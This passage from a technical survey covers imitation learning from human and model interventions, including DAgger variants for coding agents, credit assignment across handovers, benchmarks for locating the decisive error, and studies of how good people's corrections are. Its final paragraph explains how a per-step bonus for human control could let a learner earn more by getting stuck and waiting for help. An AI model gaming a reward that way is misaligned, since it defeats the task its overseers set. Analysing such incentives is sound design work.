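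| Without masking the learner's steps | 17% | 31.8% |
| Without removing repetitive trajectories | 11% | 36.4% |

At 32B, almost all of the gain disappeared when the learner also trained on its own steps from before the handover, so a passing test at the end was not evidence that those steps were worth copying. The repetition filter removed trajectories that had passed the tests but in which the agent took an identical action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. These made up less than 9% of the data at 7B and less than 4% at 32B.

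Lauffer and colleagues also compared handovers at different times, using equal amounts of data. Scores were 31.0% when the supervisor took over in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. They conclude that the learner gains more from later handovers, but the difference between the lowest and highest scores is only eight tasks out of 500.

DAgger's guarantee does not apply to this method. The learner's half of each trajectory comes from its policy before training, so as the policy changes, the recorded states become less like the ones it reaches. Collecting new trajectories after each round of training would reduce this mismatch.

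### DAgger with small coding models

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) did repeat the collection in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. Their learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the supervisor was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Training took five rounds, each with 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, another set of real software issues.

The learner and supervisor shared control in two ways. In the DAgger-style version, a weighted coin toss decides which model acts at each turn. In the AggreVaTe-style version, the learner acts for a random number of turns, up to 40, and then the supervisor finishes. In both versions, the supervisor gives its own action for every state, whichever model is acting, and the learner trains to copy that action. The second version uses AggreVaTe's handover but does not train on its cost-to-go estimates.

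The baselines were three common ways to train an agent:

- Supervised fine-tuning used 684 successful trajectories from the supervisor.
- In on-policy distillation, the learner acts alone and the supervisor model scores each token by how probable it finds it.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had the learner attempt each task eight times and favoured the attempts that did better than the group's average.

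The scores are the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, leaving out 34 tasks that would not run.

| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style version beat the best baseline by 3.9 points at 4B and 3.6 points at 8B, or about 18 and 17 tasks out of 466. The GRPO baseline is hard to compare with the rest because it trained on only 293 tasks. These small models score far below the state of the art. Even among the older open systems that Li, Qiang and colleagues list, two 32B agents score 34.4% and 36.6%. The experiment is evidence about training methods for small learners, and the benefit might be different for a much stronger one.

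Two further measurements suggest that covariate shift explains at least part of the gain. Li, Qiang and colleagues let the 4B learner act alone on 100 tasks and measured how far its token probabilities differed from the supervisor's in the states it reached. During supervised fine-tuning, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126, so the learner imitated the supervisor less well in its own states later in training. With either kind of mixing, the divergence stayed near 0.10. The researchers also compared the methods with equal amounts of training data. At the largest amount, the DAgger-style learner solved 26% of a 100-task subset, and the fine-tuned learner solved 19%.

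The mixing also helped early on, when the learner was weak. After about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger-style learner solved 20% of the subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. A weak learner that acts alone soon gets into hopeless states, where the supervisor's advice is of little use.

But in the DAgger-style runs, the supervisor never took less than 60% of the turns on average, so the learner trained on states it had reached entirely by itself only by chance, in the first few turns. DAgger's guarantee requires the supervisor's share to approach zero, so it does not apply here. The result supports frequent help from a supervisor model at least as much as it supports training on the learner's own states.

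Models made the corrections in both coding studies. A programmer could plausibly take over once and finish a task, as in on-policy expert corrections, but very few would supply an action for every turn of thousands of trajectories.

### Plain imitation can avoid the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the standard account of why interaction helps. They showed that plain imitation can avoid the $T^2$ penalty if it uses the logarithmic loss $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is already the usual choice for language models. Their result for a deterministic supervisor, one that always takes the same action in the same state, is

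$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected return, so higher is better, and $R$ is the largest return possible. The learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies after seeing $n$ demonstrations, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. For a coding task that the agent either passes or fails, $R$ is 1 however long the task is. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

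This result is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given. Foster and colleagues study how much error a learner will have after $n$ demonstrations, measured over whole trajectories. Until the learner first disagrees with a deterministic supervisor, the two go through the same states. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so covariate shift does not affect it. Training with the logarithmic loss reduces this chance in proportion to $1/n$. In the earlier example, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run rose from about 10% to 63% as the task grew from 10 steps to 100. Under the conditions of the theorem, the upper bound on that chance is the same for both lengths.

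Two of those conditions are hard to meet. One is *realizability*, meaning the learner can represent the supervisor's policy exactly. The other is that $\log|\Pi|$ must not grow with the length of the task. This is reasonable when the same network parameters determine the action at every step, as in a language model, but not when each step has a separate policy. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on plain imitation across all such problems, even when mistakes are easy to repair. If the supervisor acts partly at random, both approaches need more demonstrations, and the number can again grow with $T^2$ when there is a reward at every step.

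In the experiments, a simulated walker and a learner playing the Atari game Beamrider did no worse relative to the supervisor as tasks got longer. The error grew in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy. The learners had the same neural network architecture as the supervisors, so realizability held by design.

### When interaction provably helps

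Foster and colleagues described particular cases where they expected interaction to help. In one, the supervisor's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can repair any mistake in the first. A learner that sees only demonstrations has to master the complicated pattern, while one trained with DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the repair. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but later work has found broader conditions under which interaction helps.

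One is a learner too limited to copy the supervisor. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove this source of error. A 4B model probably cannot reproduce a 30B model's policy exactly, so the theorem about plain imitation may not cover the coding experiments above.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study a learner that can represent the supervisor's value function but not its policy. The value function may be much simpler because it leaves out details such as an intricate habit for choosing between two equally good routes. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the supervisor for actions along the learner's own trajectories, and the number of queries it needs depends on the complexity of the value function. They also prove that no method that relies only on demonstrations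 can do this in general. In simulated control tasks with network supervisors, they shrank the learner's network relative to the supervisor's. OVI did better than both plain imitation and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner was much smaller than the supervisor.

Limited capacity isn't the whole explanation, because on-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning even when the learner and supervisor share an architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that imperfect supervisors are part of the reason. In their model, the supervisor follows a good policy but at each step has probability $\eta$ of acting from a noise distribution instead. The learner tries to match the good policy without the noise. If it learns only from demonstrations, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. When $\eta$ is 0.05,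 for example, only about one 100-step demonstration in 170 is free of noise. If the learner instead acts and asks the noisy supervisor about each state it reaches, a bad answer doesn't push the trajectory off course, and the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems, using models as supervisors. Their interactive method did much better than plain imitation when the supervisor was noisy, but the two performed similarly when the supervisor was clean. People also make occasional slips, though their errors may be systematic rather than random at each step.

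Robots present another difficulty because their actions are continuous. A language model can pick exactly the same token as its supervisor, but a robot arm will almost never apply exactly the same torque. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that is stable by itself, because of feedback between the system and an imperfect policy. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent this growth, so interaction is not the only remedy.

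The comparison also depends on how one counts the supervisor's work. Foster and colleagues count whole trajectories, so labelling one state costs as much as labelling a thousand. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual states. Their variant of DAgger runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the trajectory, asks the supervisor about that state alone, and updates the policy at once. Suppose that such an answer costs $C$ times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration. For a deterministic supervisor whose policy the learner can represent, the variant has a better guarantee than plain imitation at the same total cost if

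$$C \ll \frac{R}{u}$$

where $u$ is again the cost of one mistake that the supervisor can still repair. With a reward at each of 100 steps and $u = 3$, the right-hand side is about 33, so an answer could cost several times as much as a demonstrated step and still be worth buying.

Li and Zhang tested their method on four simulated walking and running tasks, with networks as supervisors. On several tasks it matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labelled states, though it gained less on the easier ones. They assume the supervisor is asked about each state separately. Labelling may take less effort per state when a person takes over for a short stretch, a case they leave to future work.

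## Tracing a correction back to the steps that caused it

When a person takes over from an agent, the learner can tell that something went wrong, but not which step caused it. In the ten-step coding example, the agent edited the wrong file at step 3, and the person took over at step 7. Suppose that at step 6 the agent changed a module unrelated to the failing test, which prompted the person to look more closely. The cause, the symptom and the response are then at three different steps, and the log marks only the response. If the learner attributes the error to the step just before the takeover, it picks step 6, which only built on the earlier edits.

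### Feedback delay in early interactive learning

Researchers first treated this as a problem of reaction time. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent and presses a button to reward or punish it. The agent learns to predict this feedback and chooses the action for which it predicts the most approval. By the time the person presses the button, however, a fast agent has moved on to other actions. TAMER therefore divides each piece of feedback among the recent steps. If step $k$ lasted from time $t_k$ to $t_{k+1}$ and the feedback arrives at time $t$, the step's share is

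$$c_k = \int_{t - t_{k+1}}^{t - t_k} f(x)\, dx$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the person's delay. Suppose that the delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and that each step takes 0.2 seconds. If the agent has just finished a step when the feedback arrives, that step gets no credit, and the three before it get a third each.

COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, addresses another ambiguity, which is what people compare an action to when they judge it. TAMER treats feedback as a fixed rating of an action, but people also judge an action by what they have come to expect. A dog trainer may praise a clumsy first attempt at sitting and ignore the same attempt a week later. COACH therefore treats feedback as an estimate of $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, the *advantage* of the action over the current policy's average. COACH uses the REINFORCE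 update, with the person's feedback in place of $R - b$. To allow for delay, it applies the feedback to an action a fixed number of steps back and gives a shrinking share to earlier actions.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. They learn from ratings rather than corrections, and their delay models account only for human reaction time. The gap between steps 3 and 7 arose instead because the error stayed hidden for several steps. A delay distribution for coding agents would have to describe how long errors stay hidden, which varies from one error to the next. But the advantage is still a standard tool for dividing credit among steps.

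### Outcome labels across a control boundary

Many robot-learning systems learn only whether each run succeeded. Applying the same method to the coding run would credit every step for the passing test, which would reinforce the wrong edit at step 3. The opposite mistake occurs when a run fails despite a person's good repair, because the repair is then penalized along with the other steps.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, propose a labelling rule that depends only on who was in control. Their method, Hierarchical Advantage-Weighted Behavior Cloning (HABC), trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. If nobody intervened, every step receives the outcome label. If somebody did, only the learner's steps after the last intervention receive it. Applied to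 the coding example, the rule gives these labels:

| Steps | Who acts | Label if the whole run gets credit | Label under HABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agent, competently | Success | None |
| 3–6 | Agent, on the wrong track | Success | None |
| 7–8 | Person | Success | None, but the learner imitates these steps |
| 9–10 | Agent | Success | Success |

The rule doesn't try to find the fault. It withholds credit from step 3 only because a person intervened later, and for the same reason it withholds credit from steps 1 and 2, which were sound. The designer gives up some correct labels to avoid wrong ones. (Another method, RLIF, treats the intervention itself as a penalty.)

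The rule also needs to state clearly which steps count as the agent's own. Fang and colleagues warn that errors in detecting interventions would corrupt the labels. If the person only sends a coding agent a message, it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as the agent's.

HABC uses the labels to train two critics, which are networks that estimate value functions. The *viability* critic estimates $p(s)$, the probability that the learner will succeed from state $s$. It trains on all the labelled steps, from successes and failures alike. The *efficiency* critic estimates $V_e(s)$, which is minus the number of steps left until success. It trains only on successful stretches, including the person's, because a failed run has no such number. Each critic then gives an advantage for the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$:

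$$A_v = z(s_{t+1}) - z(s_t), \qquad A_e = -1 + V_e(s_{t+1}) - V_e(s_t)$$

Here $z$ is the log-odds of $p$. A "gate" combines the two advantages:

$$g_t = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p(s_t))\,A_v + p(s_t)\,A_e\big)$$

When the learner trains on steps from its own successful runs, $g_t$ sets how strongly it imitates each one. If success is unlikely, $g_t$ depends mostly on whether the step improved the odds. For example, if a robot with a 20% chance of success regains its grip and the chance rises to 50%, with $A_e = 0$, then $g_t$ is about 1.8. If success is already likely, speed matters more. If a robot with a 95% chance of success fumbles for one step without getting any closer, then $A_e = -1$ and $A_v = 0$, so $g_t$ is about 0.26. The learner doesn't imitate its own steps from failed runs at all.

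Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks with a two-armed robot. The robot had to put a marker in a pencil pouch and zip it up, open a flat paper bag and put a bottle in it, and fill a snack bag and pull the drawstring. Training started from 200 demonstrations per task. Each further round added 100 runs, and an operator took over in about half of the failing ones.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, three rounds | HABC, best result after more rounds |
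|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The middle column is the fair comparison because the other methods had the same amount of extra training. HABC beat them on all three tasks. The last column shows the best checkpoints after additional rounds, in which the gate also weighted the operator's actions. Each figure is based on 50 trials.

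In the ablations, adding the efficiency critic to a version of HABC with only the viability critic shortened successful runs on every task, by between 32 and 162 frames. No ablation isolates the effect of the labelling rule. The closest comparison is with a method adapted from an earlier system called Recap, which ignores control boundaries. The viability-only version of HABC did better, but the adapted method also had a different critic and used a hard threshold to keep or discard each step, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels contributed. A test that labelled whole runs and kept everything else in HABC the same would measure their contribution.

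### Extending a correction to the states ahead

An intervention can also help predict mistakes the learner has not yet made. A car drifting towards a parked truck will probably keep drifting for the next few steps. HG-DAgger records corrections only in the states where the person drives, so the person may have to give almost the same correction many times. If people always step in early, the learner never encounters the dangerous states.

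Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address this by applying each correction to predicted states as well:

1. The learner proposes an action $a^r$.
2. A simple model predicts the states that would follow if the learner repeated $a^r$ for $H$ steps, and the screen shows this path.
3. If the path looks dangerous, the person takes over with action $a^h$.
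4. For the current state and the first $L$ predicted states, the algorithm records that $a^h$ is better than $a^r$.
5. The learner trains to imitate the person in the states where the person drove, and to prefer $a^h$ to $a^r$ in all the recorded states.

The preference loss is the DPO loss without the reference policy, and $\beta$ is again a constant that the designer chooses.

The person never judges each predicted state separately. The algorithm assumes that the same correction would suit them all, which becomes less plausible for states further ahead. If the person steers gently to the left to avoid the truck, the same action would probably still help two steps later. Ten steps later, the car might be so close to the truck that only braking would prevent a collision.

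Cai and colleagues prove a bound that expresses this trade-off. When $\beta$ is small enough, the learner's shortfall in return compared with the person is of the order

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the recorded states differ from those the learner visits by itself. $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the recorded pairs of actions differ from those the person and the learner would choose in those states. $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error. A larger $L$ covers more of the states the learner is heading toward, which lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$, but also adds more wrong labels, which raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$.

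The experiments followed this pattern. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, with predictions one second (10 steps) ahead, the success rate rose as $L$ went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. Five students with driving licences acted as supervisors. They drove 29% of the 10,000 training steps, after which the learner completed 76% of test drives. With the best rival method, people drove 49% of the steps and the learner completed 46% of test drives.

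Further tests used a trained network as the supervisor. The full method reached 81%, compared with 42% without the preference pairs. When the learner copied $a^h$ in the predicted states, it reached 36%, which was worse than not extending the correction to those states. A preference only requires $a^h$ to be better than $a^r$, which is more likely to stay true a few steps ahead than $a^h$ being the exact action to take.

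All of these experiments took place in simulation. The method also assumes that consecutive actions are similar, which is reasonable for steering but not for a coding agent, which rarely makes the same edit twice in a row.

### Replacing the first wrong step

A language model's solution to a hard mathematics problem is a single output, but it can run to hundreds of reasoning steps, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits or blames them all together. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, train on a correction to one step. The supervisor is the learner itself, with access to a reference solution that a person has usually written. Their method, Intervention Training, works as follows:

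1. The model attempts a problem and gets the wrong answer.
2. The same model compares its attempt with the reference solution, picks out the first wrong step and writes a replacement.
3. The model continues from the replacement 32 times. The researchers keep the correction if at least one attempt reaches the right answer.
4. The model trains to imitate the steps before the error and the replacement. Reinforcement learning follows.

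The first error is chosen on the assumption that it often causes the later ones, which may disappear once it is fixed. To test the corrections themselves, Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and had the model continue from different points.

| Where the model continues from | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
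|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.07% | 31 |
| After a replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

Retrying from just before the error made almost no difference. On these problems, finding the wrong step was not enough, and the model also needed a better step to continue from. Most of the benefit depended on the reference solution.

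The researchers then compared ways of training on the corrections, using 235 problems. After training on the earlier steps and the replacement, the model solved 202 of them at least once. It solved 162 when they left out the earlier steps, and 111 when they added the successful continuation. Adding the continuation may have narrowed the range of solutions the model tried.

This differs from what Lauffer and colleagues found with coding agents, where training on the learner's own steps before a handover removed almost all the gain for the larger model. Their handovers came at random turns, so the earlier steps could include mistakes. In Intervention Training, the model has checked the steps it keeps, which may explain the difference.

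Intervention Training followed by reinforcement learning gave a modest gain over reinforcement learning alone. On 40 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench, the original model scored 11.68%, reinforcement learning alone raised this to 23.46%, and the combination reached 25.62%. The averages across all four test benchmarks were 25.1, 32.0 and 34.9, in the same order.

The same approach would be harder to apply to an agent, because going back means restoring files, databases or physical surroundings as well as text. There is also rarely a worked solution to compare the agent's steps with, so somebody has to find the error from the record of the run.

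### How accurately people and models find the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out to measure this with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from systems in which several language-model agents work together. Let $\tau$ be the failed trajectory, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the trajectory that results from replacing the action at step $t$ with a correct one and adjusting the later actions to match. The *decisive error* is the earliest mistake whose correction would have been enough:

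$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \tau \text{ fails and } \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds}\,\}$$

By this definition, the decisive error in the coding example is step 3, provided the search in step 2 was sound. Three experts read the logs and labelled them by judging what would have happened. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The best automatic method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best method for identifying the responsible step was right in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing on the shorter logs. These experiments mostly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o on the logs from the benchmark's hand-built system. When the model read a whole log at once, it named the right agent in 59.77% of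 cases and the right step in 6.90%.

Newer models do better, but in most runs they still miss the step that caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. It defines the root cause as the earliest step that introduced an error that contributed to the failure and was never repaired. A median of 48 more steps followed the root cause. The best method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 24.1% of the runs. On a subset of 200 runs, the best result across five models was 31.5%.

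People also find this difficult. When two of the 22 annotators, all graduate students in computer science, labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements, but there were so many that part of a model's apparent error may come from the labels.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement between two annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) on which step was the first mistake. The runs were shorter, at around 30 steps for software and computer-use tasks, and the criterion was stricter. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed the state, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path to a solution.

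Even so, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in only 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed computer-use runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels did better than these much larger models, so people's corrections can, to some extent, teach a model to find first mistakes.

The root cause of a failure can remain uncertain even when several models try to identify it. *ReCast* (2026) had three models from different companies each identify the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, about half, while 384 needed manual review.

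The labels in Rahman and colleagues' data also show why the visible symptom is a poor guide to the cause. In software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of this difference arises because hard tasks contain more errors of every kind. But it is also consistent with mistakes building on one another, so the step a supervisor notices is often a late one. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct by itself.

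### Measuring the cause by restarting the agent

All of these benchmarks rely on someone's interpretation of the log. Different definitions can also identify different steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, distinguishes the decisive step from the *origin*, the earliest step at which the state went off course in a way that led to the failure. If the coding agent misread its search results at step 2, the origin comes before the wrong edit.

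Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced judgment with measurement. They rebuilt the state of a failed coding run after a given step, let the same agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it passed the tests. This gives $V(h_t)$, the agent's probability of success after history $h_t$, within the steps it has left. The loss at step $t$ is

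$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

which is the negative of the advantage if the environment is deterministic. The losses over a failed run add up to the agent's probability of success at the start. If an agent solves a task half the time and its chances fall from 0.5 to 0.1 at one step, that step accounts for 80% of the failure. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss.

The researchers applied this to 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified by an agent with 27 billion parameters, using 15,576 restarts. They also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The researchers tested 95 of the steps the models named, and the agent's chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. A software engineer labelled some of the same runs, and the chance did not fall at 5 of the 10 labelled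 steps tested. With only one person and 10 labels, that comparison is rough at best.

The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, and at 81% of decisive steps the agent only read something. In the coding example, the measured cause could therefore be the search at step 2, after which the agent settled on the wrong idea, rather than the edit that put the idea into the code. A person at step 7 would have little reason to suspect that search.

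The judges' score is low partly because the decisive step is often not clear-cut. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the exact decisive step in only 28% of trials. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single turning point in about 43% of the failing runs in their data. A training method that attributes each failure to one step will therefore be wrong about many runs, no matter how accurate its judge is.

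The curves also measure what this particular agent can recover from. A programmer may easily repair a state that the agent can't, so a takeover can still succeed long after the agent can no longer succeed on its own.

A rough location may be enough to decide how far to go back. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting a run from the beginning, once a fresh attempt had clearly better odds than continuing, would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting after the step a judge had labelled would lower it by 3 to 8 points, because the judges often flagged the error late and some flagged mistakes in runs that were going to succeed. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent passed 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

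## What the corrected steps themselves teach

In the coding example, the person undid the agent's changes at step 7 and fixed the fault at step 8. Most of the methods described so far would train the learner to imitate those two steps. That makes sense if the person acted well and the learner could have done the same with what it knew. When either condition fails, the designer can instead ask people for particular kinds of steps, or use their steps only as hints about what to try.

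### Giving the person's steps more weight

A robot that makes coffee can carry the pod to the machine along many paths, but only a precise sequence of movements will get it into the holder. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, call such places bottlenecks. They expect operators to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and to hand back control once it is through. If operators do this, their steps show which part of the task is hard and how to get through it.

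HG-DAgger discards the robot's own steps. Mandlekar and colleagues warn that this can change the robot's behaviour so much that it starts making new mistakes elsewhere. But if the designer keeps everything and the operator drove a tenth of the time, nine tenths of the new data only repeats what the robot already does. Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), keeps both kinds of steps and samples them in the proportions

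$$q(s,a) \propto \alpha\, \rho_I(s,a) + \rho_R(s,a), \qquad \alpha = \frac{|D_R|}{|D_I|}$$

Here $\rho_I$ and $\rho_R$ count how often action $a$ occurs in state $s$ in the operator's data $D_I$ and the robot's data $D_R$. If the operator drove a tenth of the time, $\alpha$ is 9, so each of the operator's steps counts nine times as much as one of the robot's, and each group supplies half of the training examples.

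In the experiments, operators controlled a simulated arm by moving a smartphone. Training began with 30 demonstrations, and each method then received about the same amount of additional human data. One operator supervised the task of threading a rod through a ring, and three supervised the coffee task.

| Training | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
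| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Both kinds of steps, unweighted | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The weighting explains only part of IWR's lead. Compared with the unweighted mixture, it raised the success rate from 80.0% to 87.3% on the threading data from the HG-DAgger runs, but only from 86.0% to 87.3% on the data from IWR's own runs. Some of the benefit therefore came from collecting data with a better robot. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

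IWR also trains the robot to imitate its own steps just before each takeover, which are among the most likely to be wrong. Lauffer and colleagues' larger coding model did better when they masked such steps.

### Going back before going forward

IWR uses whatever corrections operators happen to give. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, instead give operators two rules:

1. Recover, then correct. The operator first moves the robot back to a situation that is familiar from the demonstrations, and then completes the current part of the task from there.
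2. Stop after the intervention. The episode ends as soon as the operator has finished.

A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the robot's grippers were most often in the demonstrations. The learner then trains by ordinary imitation on the demonstrations, the operator's steps and any of its own runs that succeeded without help.

Recovery steps undo progress, so an expert in a hurry might not take them. Hu and colleagues argue that these steps are worth copying because they are easier to learn than rescuing a failed attempt. When a robot is hanging a shirt, for example, the shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable positions, but the hanger fits into the collar in only a few, so backing away takes less precision than fixing a failed insertion. A robot that can back away can also try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot always recovers from a failure, it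 has a 94% chance of succeeding within four attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the benefit of retrying may be smaller.

The second rule keeps the data close to what the learner will face alone, because after a rescue, the rest of the task starts from a state the person helped produce. In the coding example, RaC would keep the undoing at step 7 as the recovery and the repair at step 8 as the correction, then end the run.

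In RaC's main experiment, a two-armed robot learned to hang a shirt from 5 hours of data and succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but the robots and networks differed, so the comparison is rough. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations and also did better than HG-DAgger. In a simulated assembly task, ending the episode after the intervention worked better than letting it continue. Later policies recovered and succeeded more often, although they had also had more training of every kind.

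Without the rules, operators rarely supply recoveries. Hu and colleagues sampled episodes from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and found at least one recovery in only 3.68% of them. Operators who intervened under HG-DAgger mostly continued the task from wherever the robot had got stuck.

### How good people's corrections are

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, measured the quality of corrections that people gave without such rules. Eight participants, all familiar with remote control of robots, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The recordings contain about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm in about 40,000 of them. (The study also examined timing, and found that people tended to step in when progress had stalled.)

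To score an action, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and its value function. The only reward came at the end of the task, so an action that leads to the goal in $n$ steps has a value proportional to $\gamma^n$, and the value reveals how much time is left. The score is

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal after action $a$, and $a^*$ is the reference policy's action. A score of 1 is as good as the reference, and an action with a score of 2 doubles the time to the goal.

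Human interventions scored 3.16 on average, compared with 1.91 for full human demonstrations. In 83.0% of the takeovers, the arm approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30.1% it ended up further away. Depending on the participant, 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections were better than the action the robot had proposed.

These figures may understate how well people teach. A deliberate retreat, as in RaC, would count as negative progress, so some of the 30.1% may have been useful. The participants also had to move a simulated arm with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views. A programmer editing a file doesn't have this difficulty, so the scores are weak evidence about corrections to code.

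Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the participants' actions with those of the learner's final policy in the same states. The policy's actions had equal or higher value, although people and policy both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that the two used different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about quality, because a clumsy version of the same strategy would also have a lower value. But if they are right, copying even a good correction can interfere with learning, because the learner has to follow the person's strategy in some states and its own in the rest.

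### Using corrections as a hint

A compromise is to copy people closely only where they are consistent. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, looked at 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging a decorative knot. The operators moved in similar ways when picking the knot up, but their movements varied in states that required high precision. The researchers' method, SiLRI, uses reinforcement learning to maximise the return under the constraint

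$$\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert \le \kappa\, \sigma_\beta(s)$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the average human action in state $s$, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is the spread of people's actions in that state, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The learner must stay close to people's actions where they agree and can depart from them where they vary. On real robots, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL took. HIL-SERL adds people's steps to the robot's own experience without such a constraint. But agreement is only a rough guide to quality, because operators may all make the same unnecessary detour, or they may vary because two strategies work equally well.

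Teegavarapu and colleagues designed the Q-OIL algorithm in response to their findings, and it has no such constraint. The learner trains by reinforcement learning, with a small bonus $b$ for each step in which a person was in control. The bonus encourages it to try what the person did, and the task reward then determines whether that was worth doing.

A bonus of this kind can raise the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover, because reinforcement learning normally values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the coding example, the wrong edit at step 3 would gain value because a person later repaired it. With $b = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a takeover of 100 steps could be worth about 1.6 in bonuses, while finishing the task is worth only 1. The learner might then earn the most by getting stuck and waiting for help.

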